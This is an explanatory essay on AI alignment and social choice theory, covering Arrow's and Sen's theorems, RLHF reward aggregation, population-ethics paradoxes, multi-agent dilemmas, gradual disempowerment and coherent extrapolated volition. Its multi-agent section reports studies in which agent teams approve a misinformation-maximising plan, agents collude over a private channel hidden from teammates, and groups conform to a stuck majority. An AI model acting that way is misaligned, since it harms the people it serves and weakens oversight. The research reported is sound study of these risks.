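When there are at least three options and more than one person, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails on consistency, as Ana, Ben and Cara found. The *Borda count*, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, fails on independence. Suppose five people rank three chatbot answers, with two points for first place and one for second. Three people rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins by 7 points to 6 for X. If those two people then move Z below X, so that their ranking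 is Y, X, Z, X wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether X is better than Y.

### From voters to raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the raters are like voters and the model's answers are like candidates. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically. Arrow's theorem makes a different claim, that no rule meets all his conditions, but reasonable rules can indeed disagree. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if we count only first choices. If we instead eliminate answer 3, which has the fewest first choices, its supporters move to answer 1, which wins with 55%. Two developers could therefore hire the same raters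 and build different models, and Mishra reasonably asks developers to publish the rules they use.

Mishra also uses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. In Sen's example, two men have one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. But both men would prefer that Prude read it instead. Sen showed that no method can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of at least two people.

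Sen's theorem doesn't support Mishra's claim that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows only that a conflict will arise for some possible set of preferences, and the people who use a particular system may not have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study what RLHF actually computes. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. The usual method, Bradley–Terry, assumes that a rater prefers X to Y with probability

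e<sup>r(X)</sup> / (e<sup>r(X)</sup> + e<sup>r(Y)</sup>)

and picks the scores that make the raters' actual comparisons most likely. Ge and colleagues assume that the score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that Bradley–Terry, along with a large family of similar methods that minimise a convex measure of error, can then violate the Pareto condition. Such methods can also violate a second condition: if a linear score can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the method should return that ranking.

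A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose four answers differ in detail and accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Most raters (80%) like both features but care four times as much about accuracy as about detail, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 20% dislike detail and ignore accuracy, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Because A and B are equally accurate, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the majority's preference for A over B only by giving detail a lot of weight. The best-fitting weights are roughly 0.76 for detail and 0.29 for accuracy. C then scores 0 and D scores about −0.006, so the reward model ranks C above D even though every rater prefers D.

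This failure depends on the linear score. Ge and colleagues note that an unrestricted reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences, though they doubt that this is practical for RLHF. They also design a linear rule that meets both conditions and two more. It starts from the number of rivals that each answer beats in majority contests, and never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. They emphasise that their results are theoretical and not an attempt to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests an algorithm that violated the two main conditions less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data.

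Developers also hear from only a sample of people, about a sample of questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that a problem like Arrow's remains in this setting. If each question has three or more possible answers, and any combination of collective rankings is allowed, no method satisfies a convergence requirement along with probabilistic versions of the Pareto and independence conditions. The paper also proves a more general theorem, which shows that a cyclic structure among the possible rankings makes these conditions incompatible.

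Qiu's result for yes-or-no questions is more encouraging. With a large enough sample, majority voting comes close to the result that agrees with as many of the population's preferences as possible. Halving the permitted error takes at least four times as many responses, and more if the model's behaviour can vary in complex ways. This result does not rule out cycles in RLHF, which often uses comparisons between two answers. Ana, Ben and Cara's three votes were also choices between two options, and each produced a clear majority, but the combined results formed a cycle.

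### A conflict within one person's values

The most general of the four arguments holds even when people agree. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley mentions Arrow's theorem only to set it aside, although Großmann describes the argument as a use of results from social choice. The paper's main example is a paradox from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which we can illustrate with four worlds.

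| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people with welfare 100 |
| 2 | The same 10 people with welfare 101, and 10,000 others with welfare 1 |
| 3 | 10,010 people with welfare 2 |
| 4 | 10,010 people with welfare 3 |

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, since the original ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2 because it replaces great inequality with equality and almost everyone gains. World 4 is better than world 3 because everybody is better off. But many people think that a small population with wonderful lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. That makes world 1 at least as good as world 4, which completes a cycle. A system that ranks all possible outcomes consistently must therefore violate at least one of these four intuitions.

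Eckersley proposes that systems which make high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. A system could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. Eckersley proves that it must then leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided, because if it left only one undecided, the others would settle it. Alternatively, a system could assign probabilities to which outcome is better. In a cycle of n steps, at least one condition then has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is at least 25% with four worlds.

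These results assume that the intuitions are worth keeping and that the system would otherwise rank every pair of outcomes. A system that learns values from people's choices has the same problem if it still learns a complete ranking. An uncertain system still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a human, look for a better option, choose at random or do nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal.

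### How much follows

The theorems rule out a method that meets every condition, but a method that breaks one condition can still be tolerable. Arrow's first condition is especially demanding because the method must work for every possible set of preferences, including sets that may never occur. If each of three people picks one of the six possible rankings of three policies at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6%) produce a cycle. Real preferences are not random, so they could produce cycles more or less often.

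The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting is consistent when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Suppose three residents want 5, 10 and 30 patrols a day. Ten beats any larger number with the votes of the first two residents, and any smaller number with the votes of the last two. This condition would often hold for the number of patrols, but it fails once the choice also includes where the patrols go and whether to buy lighting instead. Even when it holds, the resident who wanted 30 patrols may find 10 unacceptable.

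Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose each resident scores the three policies out of 10.

| | Software | Equal patrols | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 13 |

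The rankings are the same as before, but equal patrols are now clearly ahead. It is hard to know, though, whether a point means the same to everyone. If Cara cares three times as much as her scores suggest, lighting wins with 33 points, against 31 for equal patrols and 25 for the software. Cara also has a reason to exaggerate. An AI system might use her behaviour to estimate how strongly she feels, but behaviour is ambiguous evidence, as the gambler's 20 paydays showed.

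Even when scores are comparable, developers have to decide how to use them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under the kind of linear model Ge and colleagues use, maximising social welfare becomes a standard optimisation problem. It also describes how to build in aims other than maximising the total. This is useful technical progress, but it doesn't settle which aim a developer should choose.

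Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the preferences on which society generally agrees. They do not require a complete ranking, since society might agree that X is better than both Y and Z without agreeing on how to rank Y and Z. They expect near-universal agreement on some important matters, such as saving lives, and more agreement within small groups than across humanity. But their definition does not settle the choices that people disagree on. If the town has no agreed ranking of its three policies, the system counts as socially aligned whichever it chooses, and Korinek and Balwit accept that such choices will be contentious.

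Sen's theorem gives some reason for caution even about unanimous preference, which would seem to be the safest part of a partial ranking. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether AI agents avoid an option when everyone involved prefers another, but only when every relevant authority also explicitly permits the preferred option, so that choosing it violates nobody's rights. This condition makes the requirement hard to object to, but it excludes most real disputes.

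Another reply is that people can negotiate instead of using a fixed rule. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports 600 debates in which pairs of AI agents divided scarce medical resources among eight patients. In several cases, neither agent's first proposal was ethically adequate, but their final agreement met fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. Negotiation can find compromises that nobody had listed. But debates between AI agents are weak evidence about people, and Arrow's theorem would still apply to a negotiation that turned any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking.

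Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory when people's feedback conflicts. Ge and colleagues describe it as a position paper without technical results, and see their own work as the kind of analysis it calls for. The proposal is compatible with all the impossibility theorems. Developers who train one model on many people's comparisons are already using some method of aggregation, and the theory helps them find out which conditions that method violates and whether another would suit them better. The theory can't make Cara content with equal patrols, which she ranked last. She might accept the decision because she accepts the method, but the theorems give her no reason to accept that method over another that would have given her lighting.

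## When many aligned systems act at once

AI systems that each satisfy their own user may together produce an outcome that all of those users reject. A town that can't agree on what a single system should do could give every resident their own. Each system would then have only one person to satisfy, so the town wouldn't need a rule for combining Ana's, Ben's and Cara's preferences. But the residents would still share the combined result of what all the systems do.

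### Two loyal agents

Dana and Emil are disputing their late mother's estate of £60,000. Each has an AI legal agent that tries to do what its operator wants, which is to get as much of the money as possible. An agent can settle by offering an even split, or it can litigate by filing a large number of motions. If both settle, Dana and Emil get £30,000 each. If only one agent litigates, its operator gets £50,000, the other sibling gets nothing, and the remaining £10,000 goes on legal costs. If both litigate, the costs come to £40,000 and the siblings get £10,000 each. The table gives these amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, with Dana's first.

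| | Emil's agent settles | Emil's agent litigates |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's agent settles | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Dana's agent litigates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Emil's agent settles, Dana's agent can get her £50,000 by litigating or £30,000 by settling. If Emil's agent litigates, Dana's agent can get her £10,000 by litigating or nothing by settling. Litigating is therefore better for Dana whatever Emil's agent does, and the same reasoning leads Emil's agent to litigate too. The siblings end up with £10,000 each, when they could have had £30,000 each if both agents had settled. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

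Both agents are competent and satisfy the narrow definition of alignment, yet Dana and Emil would each reject the result in favour of another that was available. Competence and narrow alignment in every system therefore don't guarantee an outcome that the operators endorse. One case is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise. Everyone who loses has a loyal agent, so the harm isn't an externality that falls on bystanders. Making the agents more loyal wouldn't help, because neither was disloyal.

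The result depends on several assumptions. The payoffs have to include everything the operators care about. If Dana and Emil each valued a pound for the other at more than two-thirds of a pound for themselves, both agents would settle. The agents also choose only once, can't see each other's choice first, and have no enforceable agreement. Finally, each agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the siblings use copies of the same model, an agent might reason that the other copy will make the same choice it does. It would then compare only the payoffs of 3 and 1, and settle. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

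The agents would avoid this problem if both aimed to maximize the siblings' total. Each would then settle whatever the other did, because 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 2. But agents that share a goal can still get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose two hospitals' AI systems both aim to save as many patients as possible and have to exchange records. They save three extra patients a week if both use a new format, one if both use the old format, and none if the formats differ. As long as one system uses the old format, the other saves more patients by using it too, so both can stay with it indefinitely.

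### Whether alignment composes

Großmann argues that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group of systems can fail to be aligned even when every system in it is. If aligning a model is supposed to make it safe to deploy, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. Researchers can define a separate kind of alignment for groups, but Großmann takes the need for one as a sign that aligning the individual models did not guarantee an aligned group. The same problem arises when groups of agents deal with people and institutions, so somebody has to establish alignment again at each level.

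The estate case supports this claim only in the weaker sense that composition can fail, not that it always does. Many groups of aligned systems may do well. Engineers also routinely check each level separately, testing a bridge even after they have tested every bolt. The claim is mainly a problem for anyone who hopes that aligning one system at a time will be enough.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that giving everyone a loyal system could leave society less healthy than before. When everyone can do more with the help of such a system, society becomes more complicated, and people find it harder to follow important international developments or to hold the economy accountable for their well-being. People who can't tell what someone else's system is doing, or whether it is fair, have reason to fight over it or to race to match it. Critch expects this instability to increase the risk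 of an existential catastrophe, and doesn't think making the systems even more loyal would reduce it.

A small change to the estate case shows how this could happen. Suppose Dana and Emil both upgrade to agents that can file ten times as many motions. If both litigate, the extra costs leave each sibling with £2,000 instead of £10,000. Both agents still litigate, because a sibling who settles alone gets nothing.

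Critch proposes building systems that fit into society from the start. Such a system would be transparent, and people other than its user could see that it was beneficial and fair. One objection is that a loyal system could itself help people understand and change society. A very capable system might even make itself more transparent because its user needs a stable society to live in. Critch accepts that this could happen but doesn't want to rely on it. The estate case partly supports this caution, since Dana's agent could understand the dilemma perfectly and still have no better move. Critch's personal estimate is that an existential catastrophe is more likely to come from problems like these than from individual systems that are misaligned with their users or creators.

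### How people could gradually lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most detailed account of how loyal AI systems could together cause a disaster. They argue that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests today, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that they can't run without human work and thought, so they have to serve people to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

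In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money because their work is useful, and businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend. If AI systems become able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people, firms that keep employing people will tend to lose to firms that don't. Workers and employers will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the shift to AI. Unless governments redistribute money on an unprecedented scale, people will lose most of their income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces.

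People could lose this influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 70% to 7%. People then have twice as much to spend. But if total spending on land stays the same share of the economy, land prices rise twentyfold, and people can afford only a tenth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call a shrinking share *relative disempowerment*. They call it *absolute disempowerment* when people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

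Culture has depended on people too. Customs needed human communities to practise them, so the most harmful ones tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what a culture contains, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early and mostly harmless example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

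Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to keep enough of them content. A government that lives off oil revenue needs its citizens less, so it can be less responsive to them. If AI systems generate most tax revenue and do the work of officials and police officers, every government could be in a similar position. The security forces would also have fewer people who could refuse an order. Elections could continue but matter less and less, even if nobody had deliberately seized power.

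Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to correct a failing economy, or the other way round, can move the problem from one to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

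All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying. A company's system cuts costs as the board asked, a ministry's system drafts regulations, and someone's AI companion is as patient as its user hoped. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from human interests even while each system successfully follows its local goals. A firm that keeps employing people is in the position Dana would be in if only her agent settled.

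If every system is loyal to its operator, each one still serves somebody, so the argument doesn't make clear how humanity as a whole could lose control, rather than only the people who don't own the systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that some might in effect own themselves. But a system that owns itself has no operator to be loyal to, so it isn't aligned in the narrow sense. Competition is a better explanation. An owner who tells the company's system to put people before profits may lose the company to a less scrupulous rival, so even owners could have little choice. For people who own nothing, it makes little practical difference whether the owners are still in control.

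### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their account, feedback only makes things worse. A loss of economic influence, for example, weakens political influence, which weakens economic influence further. Jedlička argues that history also contains plenty of feedback in the other direction, because people notice what a technology is doing, organise against it and change how others use it. In the historian Alex Roland's view, a technology makes new things possible, but people decide whether to do them.

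People may act before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank is about to fail, and so cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI systems to replace them could likewise strike or vote for a ban long before the systems are able to replace them. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

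Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because each loss of influence makes it harder to resist the next. But they mostly assume, rather than show, that resistance would fail. Jedlička is right that resistance makes their scenario less likely than a simple extension of current trends would suggest. Still, gradual disempowerment only has to be possible to refute the claim that loyal systems guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička also argues that the most consequential disruptions may come partly from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI. People who resist could therefore avoid disempowerment and still end up with an outcome nobody wanted.

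### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have begun to test whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. Großmann cites several studies from 2026 as evidence that they may not, but notes that the studies define "aligned" differently and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Unlike the estate case, then, these studies can't prove that alignment fails to compose. They can show whether the good behaviour that developers measure in a single agent carries over to a group.

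*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, whose members had different roles but a common goal. Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, such as a mortgage lender that had discriminated between borrowers. The other two were software tasks. One was to choose the 50 news articles that would get the most views, when false articles tended to get more. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

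With Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. An AI grader scored each proposal's ethics by how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because they refused the job more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

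The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split up each task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one of the software runs, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced algorithm.

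A defender of individual alignment could reply that Opus 4.1 wasn't aligned well enough, and the results for a newer model, Opus 4.5, partly support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 for the news task, although single agents and teams both behaved better than before. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, one of which scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. So better individual training sometimes carries over to a team, but the team must be tested to find out whether it has.

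Another way for a group to go wrong is through conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which one it wanted to support. They did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly every case, the chance that an agent chose opinion A fitted the formula

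P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the state of the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time, so the group tends towards A. But if 95% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 4% of the time, and the group stays with B. If h is 0.5 instead, the agent chooses A 17% of the time even when 95% of the group supports B, so the group starts to drift back to A. When β is 2, a group can get stuck on the side it doesn't lean towards if h is below about 0.27.

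De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned. By their measurements, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. Outsiders can also push a group into this state. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed those agents. When the opinions were about renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

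In this study, "aligned" means only that agents follow their own default. One of the opinion pairs was cats against dogs, and an agent that sides with the majority on that question hasn't betrayed anyone. The agents also had no memory and couldn't give each other reasons, and the commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. The result matters more where the default is what an operator wants and the agents can see what their peers are doing, as they could in the attack on Hugging Face.

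*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would work against their group if they could talk privately. Teams of agents shared a task, such as dividing up software jobs or moving patients between hospitals, and were supposed to get the best result for the whole team. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it to collude. An AI judge then scored what the pair wrote for collusion, from 0 to 5, and the researchers measured whether the pair's actions gained them an advantage over the rest of the team.

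Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). But the pair's advantage rose by only 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), which is consistent with no effect. Nakamura and colleagues found a clear advantage for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, when they tested it more thoroughly, but they had picked it because its first results looked high. Some of the private messages were also innocent, such as one in which an agent suggested that the two of them avoid taking the same task. The study is therefore better evidence that private channels change how agents talk than that they harm a team's results. It also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

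### Bargains and warnings

A natural reply to the estate case is that two capable agents would negotiate rather than lose £40,000 to lawyers. Suppose they sign a contract under which a sibling who litigates while the other settles must pay the other £25,000. Litigating against a sibling who settles then brings £25,000 instead of £50,000, which is less than the £30,000 from settling too. If the other sibling litigates, settling brings £25,000, compared with £10,000 from litigating. Both agents now settle out of loyalty to their operators.

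For an agreement between agents to work, the agents must be able to communicate, somebody must be able to tell which side broke it, and a court or other authority must penalize that side. AI systems might have one advantage over people here, because one system could let another inspect its code and instructions. But the inspecting system would also need proof that the system it inspected is the one that will act.

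Agents can sometimes avoid litigation without a contract if they may meet again. Suppose each agent settles until the other litigates, and then litigates in every later dispute. If the chance of another dispute of the same kind is always at least 50%, neither gains by litigating first, because it would get an extra £20,000 now but lose at least that much on average in later disputes. This may be true of companies that deal with each other every week, but siblings usually divide an estate only once.

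Bargaining also protects only the people whose agents take part. The loyal agents of two shops could end a price war by agreeing to keep prices high, which would benefit both owners and hurt their customers. Bargaining becomes harder as the number of parties grows. An agreement among a hundred companies to keep humans in important jobs may collapse if one company refuses to sign and takes business from the rest.

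Aligned systems could also warn their operators of coming problems, but a warning helps only if the system foresees the problem, the operator listens, and the operator has a better option. Concerns were ignored in Shen and colleagues' teams, though by other agents rather than by operators. Dana has no better option. Her agent can explain the dilemma to her in full, but litigating is still her best choice until Emil agrees to something. A manager whose system warns that replacing staff will weaken everyone's influence in the long run is in the same position if competitors are replacing theirs.

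### Institutions

Courts, regulators and other institutions can change everyone's incentives at once. If a court charged each side £25,000 for flooding it with motions, each agent would gain at most £25,000 by litigating and could lose money, so both would settle and nobody would pay the fee. But the fee could also stop someone with a good case from bringing it. Großmann notes that many institutions have relied on the time and money it takes to submit hundreds of applications, comments or filings. AI systems can reduce that time and money enough to overwhelm an institution that expects people to do the work by hand.

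Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that we should think of AI as a *normal technology*, whose effects will still depend on people and institutions. On this view, courts would deal with a flood of motions much as they have dealt with earlier changes. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but replies that they adapt to new capabilities and incentives in ways that can create new risks. For example, a court might cope with the flood by letting an AI system decide the cases, which would remove people from one more part of the state.

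Designers can also build institutions into groups of agents. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human organisations don't assume every employee shares their goals. They separate duties, so that the person who makes a payment isn't the one who approves it. The paper proposes doing the same with AI agents by giving the agents that do the work and the agents that check it different information. The system enforces these limits on information, so they don't depend on agents following instructions. If this works, a group could be more reliable than its members, which is the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found.

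The details of the structure matter. Shen and colleagues' teams also divided up work and information, and ethical concerns got lost as a result. When they varied the size, roles and connections of 90 teams, the gap remained, and adding reviewers wasn't enough to close it. Dividing the work seems to help when it makes a checker independent, but to hurt when it leaves no agent responsible for the whole. Nakamura and colleagues had more success with two specific checks, monitoring the private channel and verifying agents' claims, which both significantly reduced collusion.

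Society's institutions need to detect a loss of human influence before it has gone too far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Institutions also have to change faster than AI systems spread, and someone needs the power and a reason to change them. In the past, people often had that power because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes. The reply that institutions will adapt therefore works best if they adapt while employers and governments still need people's work and taxes.

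## Reflection: what people would want if they knew more

A court that charges both sides for filing too many motions can stop Dana's and Emil's agents from wasting their mother's estate, but it doesn't change what the siblings want. Suppose Dana wants her agent to fight for every pound because she mistakenly thinks Emil tricked their mother into selling the family home. Her agent loyally does so, but their mother actually sold the home to pay for her own care, and Dana would settle at once if she saw the bank statements.

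A person's wishes can also conflict. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays £10 each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers, three swaps take her back to her original ticket and leave her £30 poorer. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. A system that tries to give Francene or Harriet what she wants has to choose among her wishes.

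One remedy is to follow what people would want after reflection, once they had corrected their mistakes and resolved their conflicts. This is attractive because it would correct people by their own standards rather than anyone else's.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the best-known version of this idea, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would wish for under certain conditions, and then act on it. The system would start from everyone now alive and give its programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Yudkowsky stated the conditions in one sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained each clause.

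| Clause | What the system works out | Example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What people would want if they had the facts | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in this sense he wants box B |
| "Thought faster" | What they would want after more thought, or cleverer thought | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought they would prefer a simpler one |
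| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want without the traits they would rather not have | Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less of it the plan would horrify him |
| "Had grown up farther together" | What they would want after living and arguing with other people | The system should not extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell |
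| "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Which of humanity's future decisions it can already predict | Where it can't predict them, it leaves options open and waits |
| "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | How far different people's wishes agree, allowing for their strength | A weak, confused preference of 60% of people may lose to a strong, clear preference of 10% |
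| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which desires people would want it to count | It asks whether Fred wants a desire included before asking what follows from that desire |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want a different procedure | It can rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky judges how far an extrapolation can be trusted by its spread, muddle and distance. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you had it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you now. You would readily agree with a short-distance result once you heard the explanation, while a medium-distance result would seem obvious only after long education and argument. You would find a long-distance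 result incomprehensible.

Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system does less. It needs broad agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future, but much less to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the system should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

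Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay. He realised that if every change needed broad agreement, people might never manage to correct the programmers' first attempt. He decided that the rules might suit a world that humanity chose to live in, but that the starting procedure might need to let a sufficiently strong majority rewrite it. The starting procedure exists only to find out what humanity wants, and the answer could be a constitution, a different AI system or no such system at all.

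### The claim that it would secure 95% of the future's value

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest claim for a target of this kind in 2022. He estimated that if humanity solved all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what we would ideally want, usually described as coherent extrapolated volition, the chance of realising at least 95% of the future's potential value would be about 100%. He called his figures rough and off the cuff.

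The claim is close to true by definition. If "value" means what we would ideally want, then a superintelligence that successfully pursues what we would ideally want will of course realise most of the value. To learn anything from the claim, we have to substitute an actual procedure, such as Yudkowsky's, and ask what else must be true:

1. Idealising a person gives one result, or several very similar ones.
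2. Different people's idealised wishes agree enough to direct a superintelligence.
3. Fulfilling those wishes realises nearly all of the future's potential value.
4. The people who live with the result accept it.

Soares's figure relies on the first three premises, and a guarantee of endorsement also relies on the fourth. Premise 3 is true by definition if value depends on idealised wishes, but it needs a separate argument if there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants.

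Researchers who study the long-term future are often less optimistic about what alignment alone would bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses AI to solve every other problem. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and still miss most of the future's potential value. Neither work refutes Soares, whose condition is much stronger than survival or ordinary alignment, but both make it important to ask whether that condition could hold.

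### Whether a person has one idealised self

The question "What would I want if I had all the information?" may not have a clear answer. Carlsmith points out that a being with all the information would be nothing like a well-read human, and imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He says the patterns are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith can't yet appreciate, or he may have gone badly wrong.

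If a charismatic speaker convinced you that two plus two is five, we could show that you were wrong. We can't check galaxy Joe in the same way, because on the view Carlsmith is examining, your idealised wishes determine what is valuable for you, and there is no further fact for them to get right.

Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist named Maya would become an egoist if she read it. She could regard the novel as brainwashing or as an insight she has been missing, and after reading it she would call it an insight. Now suppose she also reads an aid worker's memoir. If she reads the novel first, she finds the memoir sentimental and ends up an egoist, but if she reads the memoir first, she finds the novel shallow and remains an altruist. She has read both books in either case, so telling the system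 to find out what she would want if she "knew more" doesn't settle whether it should follow the egoist's wishes or the altruist's.

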